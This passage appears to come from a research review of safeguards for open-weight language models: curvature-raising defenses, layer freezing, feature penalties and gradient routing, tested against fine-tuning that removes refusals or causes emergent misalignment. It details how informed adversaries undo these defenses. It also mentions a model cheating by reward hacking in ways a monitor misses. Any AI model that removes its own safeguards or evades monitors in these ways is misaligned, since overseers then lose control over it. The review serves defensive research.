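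The results on invented authors also depended on the model and on what the developer knew in advance. In the 2-billion-weight model, GSU's lead over the best rival defenses shrank as the attack continued. Li and colleagues also scored how readily a 9-billion-weight model reproduced the new facts, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the developer had prepared with different facts about the same authors, the defended model scored 92.85 after five passes through the attacker's data, compared with 90.92 for the undefended one. When the developer had prepared with exactly the facts the attacker would use, the defended model scored 45.08.

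### Why curvature limits the step size

Qi and colleagues attribute TAR's effect to unstable early training, which suggests a more general way to slow an attacker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this approach through curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

Suppose a network has two weights, p and q, and its loss is

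½(Lp² + q²)

The curvature is L along p and 1 along q. The gradients are Lp and q, so one update with step size η multiplies p by 1 − ηL and q by 1 − η. If L is 1, one update with step size 1 brings both weights to zero, their best value.

If L is 10,000, any step size above 0.0002 makes p overshoot zero by more with each step, and training diverges. With a safe step size of 0.0001, p reaches zero in one step, but q shrinks by only 0.01 percent per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The high curvature along p therefore slows learning in every other direction.

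For well-behaved (smooth and convex) losses, the fastest methods that use only gradients are guaranteed to finish in about

√(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance to the solution and ε is the error the trainer will accept. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies this number by about 100. A defender could also try to increase d, but a pretrained model already lies close to good settings for many tasks, and earlier attempts to move it away have not worked well. That leaves L. If L is high enough, the only safe step sizes are so small that the updates have no practical effect.

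### What SpecDef changes

The paper's own defense, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. Singular values are the amounts by which a table of weights stretches its inputs along different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a constant, then inserts an extra layer next to each of those layers to cancel the change.

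A two-weight network shows the principle. It computes

f(x) = c × w × x

and both weights start at 1. Changing w to 100 and c to 0.01 leaves every output the same. But the output is now 100 times as sensitive to a small change in c, and under a squared-error loss the curvature along c is 10,000 times as high. In a large model, every other weight then has to make do with the tiny step size that this one direction allows.

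Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by 10,000. Retraining then broke the model at all five learning rates they tried, usually within 10 steps. Before retraining, even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than about one point. Too small a multiplier can speed up retraining.

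SpecDef does not distinguish between kinds of data, so it blocks harmless fine-tuning too. A developer who releases a model with SpecDef therefore loses much of the benefit of releasing the weights, which is that other people can adapt them. By contrast, three models protected with GSU learned from economics text about as well as undefended ones.

### Delay at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also retrained models protected by ten earlier methods. They counted the steps each needed to score above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio and averaged over three runs:

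| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | RMU | TAR | *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93 | Not reached in 510 (55.8%) | Not reached in 510 (30.7%) | Not tested |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 126 | Not tested |
| 8 | 20 | 33 | 76 | Not tested |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 66 | Not reached in 510 (47.6%) |
| 30 | 10 | 23 | 66 | 126 |

TAR delayed relearning, but an attacker could shorten the delay by raising the rate. At the lowest rate, the TAR model's score rose only from 29.0 to 30.7 percent, so a researcher who tested no other rate might conclude that the knowledge was gone. At the higher rates, the model took two to three times as long as the RMU model to relearn but still passed 60 percent within 126 steps.

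The last column is harder to reconcile with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The filtered model started at 40.8 percent here, above its score on their stricter set of questions, so some of its correct answers probably came from test-taking shortcuts. The target of 60 percent is also higher than the roughly 50 percent that their unfiltered model reached after pretraining. To exceed that target, the filtered model had to learn more than the filter had withheld, possibly including the style of the test. The result shows that a filtered model's resistance depends heavily on the learning rate and the test, but it doesn't show that 126 steps replaced the missing knowledge.

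### The limit on slowing an attacker

SpecDef did better than these earlier methods in the same tests, but its inventors proved that an informed adversary can undo it, along with any other defense that works by raising the singular values of a model's weight matrices. A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions, no other way of rewriting the weights can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged.

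This requires the adversary to use a larger model. If the largest singular value is M, making the model about k times as large is enough to reduce that value to the kth root of M. If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the value to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. The model's size thus grows in proportion to k, while the defender's advantage shrinks much faster.

Rosati and colleagues checked this on a small chatbot with 360 million weights, which SpecDef had enlarged to 876 million. To restore fast training, an attacker had to enlarge the model again by a factor of about 4 when the multiplier was 100,000 in every layer, and about 10 when it was 10 million. Making the defense 100 times stronger by its own measure therefore forced the attacker to use a model only 2.5 times as large. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the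 time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

Such obstacles might stop a hobbyist with little money or skill, but Rosati and colleagues don't expect them to stop a government that wants to build weapons. They recommend these defenses for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a safeguard. Against determined attackers, they suggest looking at other approaches, such as encryption and hardware that checks what software is running.

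Filtering doesn't depend on slow training, so an attacker can't defeat it just by restoring a normal training speed. The attacker has to find the missing facts and either train the model on them or put them in the prompt.

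## Does protection hold while the rest of the network can be trained?

If a model can easily learn a behavior with whatever weights remain trainable, freezing the weights behind a chatbot's refusals should do little against harmful training data. Several teams have frozen such weights and trained the rest, and their results depend heavily on how much unwanted training the model receives.

### The first freezing test

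In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on examples of refused requests, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. Deleting the highest-scoring weights also ruined the model's general abilities, so they kept any weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3 percent of the weights, chosen this way, made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent.

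A behavior that depends on so few weights might seem easy to protect. The team froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the others on ordinary instructions and answers, which can weaken refusals by accident. They then counted the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse:

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
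| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a clear difference only with 10 examples, and Wei and colleagues considered it effective only when they froze more than half of the weights. Following earlier work, they suggested that fine-tuning had created alternative pathways around the frozen weights, but their experiment didn't test this explanation. The score shows which weights the finished model relies on, and fine-tuning might have weakened refusals through other weights even without the freeze.

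### Looking for the alternative pathways

To test the explanation directly, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples in a single language (*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*). Both models then gave many more harmful answers in all nine languages tested, which suggests that refusals in different languages depend partly on the same weights.

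To find those weights, the team multiplied each weight's change during fine-tuning by its gradient on harmful examples. They kept the top 20 percent for each of several languages, then selected the weights that appeared on every list. In the Qwen model fine-tuned on English, these shared weights made up about 9 percent of the total. When the team copied only their fine-tuned values into the original model, it gave harmful answers to 31.7 percent of English test requests, up from 0. The fully fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 50.8 percent.

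Poppi and colleagues then froze the weights they had located, repeated the fine-tuning, and searched again. The new set of shared weights did not overlap with the old one. Copying the new set into the original model produced harmful answers to 30.5 percent of the English requests, almost as many as copying the old set had. The rate of harmful answers was somewhat lower than with the old set in Chinese, at 16.2 percent instead of 20.0, and in Arabic, at 17.5 percent instead of 23.8.

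The evidence for relocation is that a different set of weights did nearly as much damage once the first set was frozen. The lack of overlap between the two sets is not evidence in itself, because a frozen weight doesn't change, so its score is zero and it cannot appear in the second set. The team froze only a small part of each model, so a larger freeze might still have worked.

### Activation patching

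*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* describes a larger test on six models from four families. It used activation patching to find which layers the damage came from, then froze those layers and repeated the attack.

Activation patching runs the original model and the damaged model on the same text. At one layer, it replaces the damaged model's activations with the original's, for the request and every token of the answer. This cancels the effect of any damage up to that layer, while the later layers keep their damaged weights. If the patched model refuses again, the damage in the later layers was not enough to prevent refusal by itself. If it still complies, the later layers can suppress refusal even when they receive the original model's activations.

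Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused 92 to 96 percent of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it refused none. Patching layer 12 restored at most 5 percent of refusals, while patching layer 15 restored 77 to 91 percent. The recovery depth is the first measured layer at which patching restores at least half as many refusals as patching the last layer does. In this model, it was layer 15 in all three training runs.

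In a control test, copying in activations from a harmless request restored at most 10 percent of refusals. The patch's effect therefore depended on the content of the activations, not just on disrupting the harmful answer.

### Freezing up to the recovery depth

These results suggest an obvious defense, which is to freeze every layer up to about the recovery depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team froze layers 0 to 17, which are 18 of its 32 layers, and trained only the rest. They chose a boundary for each of the other five models in the same way. The table gives the range over three training runs with 100 harmful examples:

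| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, with freeze | Recovery depth without freeze | Recovery depth with freeze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 19 | 22–23 |
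| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 36–40 | 43 |

Freezing the carefully located layers preserved almost no refusals in any model. As a control, the team froze the same number of layers at the other end of each network, to separate the effect of protecting particular layers from the effect of training fewer weights. This preserved between 0 and 7 percent of refusals, so by this measure freezing the located layers worked no better than freezing the others.

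In every model, the recovery depth with the freeze lies above the frozen layers. This had to happen once the attack succeeded, because the frozen layers are identical to the original's and patching them changes nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unrestricted attack had also changed layers 18 to 31, but the model could still refuse when those layers received healthy activations from layer 15. When the freeze kept the lower layers healthy, training changed the upper layers so that they suppressed refusal by themselves.

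The team varied how many layers were frozen in this model to see when the damage moved. The recovery depth stayed at 15 with layers 0 to 5 frozen, but moved to 27 or 28 with layers 0 to 17 frozen and to 29 or 30 with layers 0 to 23 frozen. As the team froze more layers, the total change to the weights fell to 55 percent of its unrestricted size, while the average change in each trainable part rose to 157 percent.

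Patching in the opposite direction supported the same conclusion. When the team copied activations from layer 28 of the attacked model into the original model, the refusal rate fell from over 90 percent to zero. When the activations came from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, the rate stayed at or above 70 percent. Together, these results are strong evidence of relocation in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, one unrestricted run already had a recovery depth of 18, so the depths alone show little movement.

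### Where freezing helped

With less harmful data, the same freeze worked well on some models. After five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 to 96 percent of harmful requests with the freeze, 16 to 24 percent with the matched control, and at most 5 percent with no protection. The freeze still worked on Llama at ten examples but failed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept 95 to 98 percent of refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept about a fifth to three fifths. The result for Yi is hard to interpret because freezing the other end of the network worked almost as well.

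The location of the frozen layers therefore did matter at low doses, which is hard to explain if learning always moves freely to whichever layers can still be trained. Perhaps training first makes the changes that lower the loss fastest, and those changes are mostly in the lower layers. When the developer freezes these layers, learning the behavior in the others may take more examples or training steps.

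A mixed dataset is a more realistic case for a company that fine-tunes models for customers. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary:

| Harmful share | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusals, matched control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The freeze hardly interfered with the intended task. At a 5 percent harmful share, the loss on held-out task answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it.

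Counting refusals may also understate the protection. The team identified refusals by standard phrases such as "I cannot" and also used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to label each answer as harmful or not. After 100 harmful examples, the classifier labeled fewer answers harmful with the freeze than without it on all six models. The difference was small for Llama-3.1-8B, where the share labeled harmful fell from 94–98 percent to 89–92 percent, but large for OLMo-2-13B, where it fell from 89–95 percent to 23–63 percent. The matched control had almost no such effect.

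Many of the answers behind this difference were neither refusals nor real help. The share of such answers rose from 7 to 30 percent with the freeze, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen model repeated the request and added that this was illegal and unethical. Such an answer lacks the usual refusal phrases but gives an attacker nothing useful. The freeze had therefore preserved some safe behavior that the main measure did not detect.

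The two OLMo models also resisted the attack when only the last layer could be trained. OLMo-2-7B still refused 66 to 73 percent of harmful requests afterward, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96 percent. The other four models refused at most 13 percent. But Qwen's answers in this test were almost never harmful, so the attack had removed its refusals without making it comply.

The position of the trainable layers mattered too. When the team trained only the first four layers, refusals fell to between 0 and 32 percent in all six models, and the classifier rated 50 to 95 percent of answers as harmful. Freezing a band in the middle of a network therefore still lets the model learn to give harmful answers through changes to the layers below it.

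### Retesting SPPFT and Safe LoRA

SPPFT, which freezes a few middle layers, leaves exactly this route open. The team behind *Refusal Localizes* froze the published layers in four models and fine-tuned all the others on 100 harmful examples. They also ran a control that froze an equally wide band higher in each network:

| Model | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, SPPFT layers frozen | Refusals, equal band frozen elsewhere |
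| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the SPPFT layers worked about as well as the control in all four models. This is consistent with the original results on ordinary and backdoor data, but it shows that they don't extend to training on harmful examples. Adapters also can't be the reason freezing fails, because this test trained the models' own weights.

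The paper also compares a projection modeled on Safe LoRA with shrinking each layer's update to the size it would have after projection, without changing its direction. This control is needed because projection makes an update smaller, which might reduce the harm by itself.

For two ordinary attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, projecting every adapted layer restored refusals to 80–96 percent, compared with 28–78 percent for shrinking the update alone. The direction of the projection therefore helped, but shrinking accounted for much of the recovery. Projection left only 8–17 percent of the update's size, and looser settings that kept more restored far fewer refusals, in some runs none. The attacks used only harmful data, so these results don't show how much useful learning would survive such strong projection.

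Projection and shrinking worked equally well against two other attacks, which the team had designed with a different defense in mind. That defense was the paper's own method for repairing finished weights, and an informed adversary defeated it.

### Restricting features instead of weights

A developer can also restrict what a model represents while leaving its weights free to change. Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior a model develops after fine-tuning on narrow, bad data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions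 and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to let a model learn a narrow bad behavior without the broad misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The one for layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features, and the researchers selected 20 of them in three steps:

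1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then found the features that had changed most.
2. They tested these features by changing them artificially. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when pushed one way and made the misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.
3. They ranked the remaining features by the size of these effects, ignoring changes strong enough to make more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

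They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × blocking loss

blocking loss = average over answer tokens of [sum over K⁺ of max(0, z − z₀)² + sum over K⁻ of max(0, z₀ − z)²]

z is a feature's strength in the model being trained, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. K⁺ contains the selected features that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. The coefficient λ scales the penalty.

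Suppose a feature in K⁺ has strength 2 on a given token in the original model. If training raises it to 2.5, the blocking loss on that token is 0.5² = 0.25, and with λ = 1,000, this adds 250 to the total loss. If training lowers it to 1.5, there is no penalty. The gradient of this loss pushes the feature back only when it moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

### Results and costs of BLOCK-EM

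Without the penalty, a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers to 40 percent of unrelated test prompts, up from 0 percent before fine-tuning. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent with almost no loss of coherence. A λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent.

The features found with financial advice also worked when the researchers fine-tuned on other kinds of bad data. At a λ of 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93 percent on average across six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14 percent relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This small loss of task performance is more impressive because the narrow task was itself to give bad advice, so the model had to keep one harmful behavior while losing the related ones.

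Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most had only a partial effect. The improvement therefore depended on selecting features that influenced misalignment. Penalizing a larger set of 42 features reduced misalignment by 95 to 98 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

The penalty worked better when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20. The penalty's gradient doesn't reach those layers, so if they are trainable, they can adapt to the task unconstrained by the penalty. With them frozen, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent and incoherence stayed close to its original level.

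### How the misalignment returned

These results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with a λ of 3,000, the model gave misaligned answers to about 32 percent of the test prompts. The blocking loss stayed near zero throughout, so the penalized features had not become active again.

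The researchers considered three explanations:

- **Changed features.** Training might have altered what the 20 features represent, so that penalizing them no longer affected misalignment. The autoencoder continued to reconstruct the layer's activations accurately, which makes this less likely. However, accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning.
- **Later layers.** The layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misaligned answers by themselves. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers, so it did not depend on changing them.
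- **Other features.** The earlier layers might have learned to pass on the misalignment through features outside the penalized set. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's for each generated token eliminated misalignment, even though the later layers kept their trained weights. The signal was therefore already present by layer 20.

The last explanation has the most support. When the researchers repeated their search on the misaligned model, they found 20 features in layer 20 that could still control misalignment, with about 60 percent of the original set's average effect. Adding new features to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long training.

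This is relocation within a single layer. In *Refusal Localizes*, the damage moved to later layers because the earlier ones were frozen. With BLOCK-EM, any layer could change, but the penalty covered at most 20 of the 4,096 directions in one layer's activations, so many unpenalized directions remained. The penalty still delayed the return of misalignment. Penalizing new features as they appear might delay it further, but this would require repeated searches during training, and penalizing more features also tends to interfere more with the intended task.

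### Removing directions from activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a model's internal representations to control what it learns from fine-tuning. Its developers choose the unwanted concepts in advance, whereas BLOCK-EM searches for features that cause the misalignment. CAFT also removes the chosen concepts, while BLOCK-EM only penalizes movement in one direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM directly with four other methods, but not with CAFT.

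Nadaf tested the same kind of removal on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He ran the original model on identical answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as careful. From the differences between the two sets of activations, he derived a small group of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions he found to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, caused misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of its answers.

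The method had a worse side effect than BLOCK-EM, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. The method may have blocked most of the relevant learning instead of separating the narrow lesson from its broader effects. The result comes from a single model, so the difference from BLOCK-EM may have other causes.

Nadaf's comparison with gradient projection is more informative about restricted updates. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for its control. Projecting the gradient prevents only certain weight changes, and other changes can still affect the same activations. When the direction is removed from the activations themselves, later layers can't use it, whichever weights produced it.

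It is also unclear how widely any fixed set of features or directions applies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Removing a direction taken from the resulting model reduced its misalignment, but removing one taken from a version trained on insecure code increased it. BLOCK-EM's features, by contrast, worked across domains. Most of those domains involved bad advice of some kind, so the training data may have been similar enough for the same features to apply.

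*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small differences in the training data, such as response length, can change how misaligned a model becomes. A defense tested on only one dataset may therefore look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Tests that would settle the question

With part of the network frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on five harmful examples but lost them after 25. The experiment didn't separate the number of harmful examples from their share of the data. The tests with 5 percent harmful data used only 100 examples in total, so just five were harmful. A customer with 10,000 examples and the same harmful share would supply 500, and nobody knows whether the freeze would still work then. To show how far the protection extends, researchers need to increase the number of harmful examples until it fails, and also vary the total amount of data.

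Protection also needs to be tested over longer training. BLOCK-EM looked successful after one pass but much weaker after two. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Fine-tuning updates may initially be perpendicular to the directions that affect safety, but the curvature of the task's loss can bend later updates toward them. A projection that works for the first few steps could therefore fail later, as in the earlier example with the weights a and b.

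Stopping training earlier may sometimes be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, on average, models had completed 93 percent of their task learning before the misalignment appeared. Stopping at the right point avoided it completely in 71 percent of cases while keeping at least 90 percent of task performance. The paper finds that CAFT offers a better trade-off but requires separate interpretability work for each model. Any restriction on updates should therefore be compared with ordinary training stopped at the same level of task performance. Otherwise, a method might appear to protect a model when it has only slowed learning.

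A fair test also needs an adversary who knows the defense. For a fine-tuning service, this adversary can choose the data but cannot switch off the restriction. SPPFT's original evaluation included no such adversary, and BLOCK-EM's experiments used standard datasets rather than data designed to avoid the penalized features.

Each of these tests should include a matched control, measure harmful answers as well as refusals, and check how the model responds to harmless requests. In *Refusal Localizes*, one attempt to repair a Qwen model brought refusals of harmful requests back to 98 percent, but the model also refused 66 percent of harmless ones.

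If freezing or penalizing a chosen part of the network still stopped a model from learning a behavior after several passes over hundreds of harmful examples, and against an informed adversary, that would be strong evidence that learning cannot easily move elsewhere. The matched control would have to fail under the same conditions, and the model would still have to learn its intended task. No published restriction has passed all of these tests. Most of the experiments also concern propensities, such as refusing or giving misaligned advice. The closest evidence on new knowledge comes from a gradient mask tested during the development of Gradient-Sealed Unlearning. The mask reduced the learning of new facts by only 24 percent.

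## Where does learning from unlabeled data go?

Deleting parameters removes unwanted knowledge only if training stored it there. A mask limits which weights labeled forget data can update. But no labeler finds every hazardous document, and the documents it misses can update the whole network. If the weights that remain after deletion have learned from those documents, the knowledge survives. Gradient routing would then have little advantage over filtering, which is simpler and does less damage to general performance.

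A labeler can miss fewer harmful documents by flagging more text, but it also flags more harmless text, as O'Brien and colleagues' word list did. If missed documents did little damage, a developer could flag only the clear cases and keep more of the harmless text.

### How absorption is supposed to work

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing some of the data on a subject seemed to confine learning from the rest. They describe three steps:

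1. Labeled forget data creates features in the removable parameters that are also useful for related text.
2. These features are active when the network processes related text without a label, so they reduce its prediction errors on that text.
3. Because the errors are smaller, training does not build the same features elsewhere in the network.

They add that the unlabeled text may strengthen the features that absorbed it. An online essay, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, makes a similar argument, describing the reserved part of the network as the path of least resistance for dangerous facts. It warns that this part must be large enough to hold them, or training will store some of them elsewhere.

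### Unlabeled examples in the two-weight network

In the two-weight network, f(x) = (a + b)x, an unlabeled example can update both weights. If labeled examples have already moved the removable weight b to 1, no error is left and a stays at 0, so deleting b removes the whole behavior.

If both weights start at 0 and the first example has no label, each learns half of the behavior, so deleting b leaves an output of 0.5.

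Real training mixes labeled and unlabeled examples. Suppose one forget example in five is unlabeled and the steps are small. Every forget example updates b, but only the unlabeled ones update a, so b moves about five times as far. When a + b reaches 1, a is about 0.17. If half the forget examples are unlabeled, a ends at about 0.33. If we instead filtered out the labeled examples and trained on the rest, the network would learn the whole behavior given enough unlabeled examples.

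The removable part can also take a larger share of each update. Suppose the network computes

f(x) = (a + 3b)x

where the factor of 3 stands for a feature in the removable part that already responds strongly to forget data. With both weights at 0, the gradients are −2 for a and −6 for b. A step size of 0.05 moves a to 0.1 and b to 0.3, and the output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Deleting b leaves only 0.1, even though b had not learned the target before the unlabeled example arrived.

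Ward and colleagues use "inoculation" for the effect where the removable parameters already predict an example well, which makes the update smaller. They reserve "absorption" for the effect where the removable parameters take a larger share of the update. Cloud and colleagues' three steps mainly describe inoculation. But the removable parameters cannot already encode a fact that appears only in missed documents, so only absorption could keep that fact out of the other weights.

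### Forest stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea in their experiment on removing forest stories by labeling only some of these stories and treating the others as retain data. Whenever labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories.

The essay reports that when half of the forest stories were labeled, the loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with gradient routing and about 0.3 with filtering. When a quarter were labeled, it rose by about 0.25 and 0.15, respectively, so both methods were much less effective with fewer labels.

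Cloud and colleagues also trained a control model with the same extra units but no routing. Deleting its units had almost no effect, so the extra units alone did not explain the result. Routing might also have raised the loss by suppressing certain words, without confining any knowledge, because it pushes the original units away from the right prediction on tokens such as "tree". In preliminary measurements, however, the routed model predicted those tokens better than a model that had never seen a forest story, and predicted the other tokens in forest stories worse, which is the opposite of what suppression would have produced.

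The larger virology experiment gave a similar result. Its labels covered only 20 tokens, and leaving those tokens out of the loss calculation reduced the lasting increase in loss on virology texts only from 0.182 to 0.171, so the removal extended to unrouted tokens.

### Why DEMix did not absorb anything

The story experiment also included DEMix, which trained one expert only on labeled forest stories and another on a much larger collection of everything else, including the unlabeled forest stories. At every level of missing labels, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories.

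DEMix runs only one expert per layer for each text. In the two-weight network, this would be like computing bx for labeled examples and ax for unlabeled ones. Even if b has already reached 1, it doesn't affect the output on an unlabeled example, so the error is still 1 and a learns the whole behavior. Absorption can work only if the removable parameters contribute to the prediction when the label is missing.

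### Measuring leakage in a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled forget data affected the weights that remain after deletion. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. The removable parameters were 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. They varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabeled.

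Filtering became much less effective as soon as it missed a few Spanish stories, while SGTM's results worsened more slowly. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, the SGTM model ended with almost the same loss on Spanish as a model that had seen none. But on English, it performed only about as well as the filtered model had after 80 percent of its training.

To compare different amounts of missed data, the team defined leakage as

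leakage = (forget tokens that give an ordinary model the same forget loss) ÷ (unlabeled forget tokens)

They found the top number by training ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. A filter could match this result only if it missed no more than about one Spanish token in 740.

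Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent until more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled. The team also varied how often the labeler marked English as Spanish. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did whenever the labeler missed some of it, and its lead was especially large when the labeler found 40 to 80 percent. Models trained with SGTM were worse at English than filtered models in most cases, although the gap narrowed as the labeler became less accurate.

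These figures may understate leakage. Deleting parameters can leave a model giving extremely low probabilities to certain tokens, which raises the loss even if the model retains the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results by adjusting each token's score, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to make model sizes easier to compare. English and Spanish are also unusually easy to separate, while virology and ordinary medicine share far more vocabulary and reasoning.

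### Leakage and model size

The team repeated the measurement in models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million weights. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabeled Spanish. All four had 64 removable hidden units per layer, so removable units fell from 12.5 percent of the units in the smallest model to about 3 percent in the largest. The removable part was evidently still large enough at these sizes.

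If the trend continued, gradient routing would have an important advantage over filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training data. In that research, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter may therefore have to catch a larger fraction of the bad documents to protect a larger model equally well. With gradient routing, lower leakage would make each missed document less harmful.

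However, the largest model in this test was only eight times the size of the smallest. It also trained for about eight times as many steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of longer training, which gives the removable features more time to form. Commercial models are thousands of times larger than the largest model tested.

### Evidence from gradients

To look for absorption more directly, Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients that individual test stories produced in a trained SGTM model with all masks off. They divided the size of the gradient in each part of the network by the size of the weights there. By this measure, Spanish stories produced larger gradients in the removable parameters than in the rest of the network, and English stories did the reverse. The removable parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.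 Further training on unlabeled Spanish would therefore have changed the removable parameters more, relative to their size, than the rest of the network.

The separation was weak in the remaining weights, where Spanish and English stories produced gradients of similar size, with the English ones slightly larger. This suggests that unlabeled Spanish does change those weights, which is hard to reconcile with a leakage of about 1 percent. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, gradients from different Spanish stories might largely cancel out. The team has not tested this. The model had also trained with every Spanish story labeled, so the measurement shows where a well-separated network would store new Spanish, but not how the separation develops when labels are missing from the start.

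Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small models that learned from rewards, with one adapter for wanted behavior and one for unwanted behavior. In these exploratory experiments, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the adapters, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. The result shows that the pattern may not appear in every use of gradient routing, but it doesn't refute Shilov and colleagues' measurements, because the setup differs from pretraining in several ways.

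They suggest that inoculation might explain some of their method's success. A third possible explanation applies to reinforcement learning. A model that already earns its reward by cheating in a way the monitor detects gains little by finding an undetected way to cheat, so it produces fewer undetected examples to learn from. This cannot explain the results on stories or Wikipedia, where the training text is fixed.

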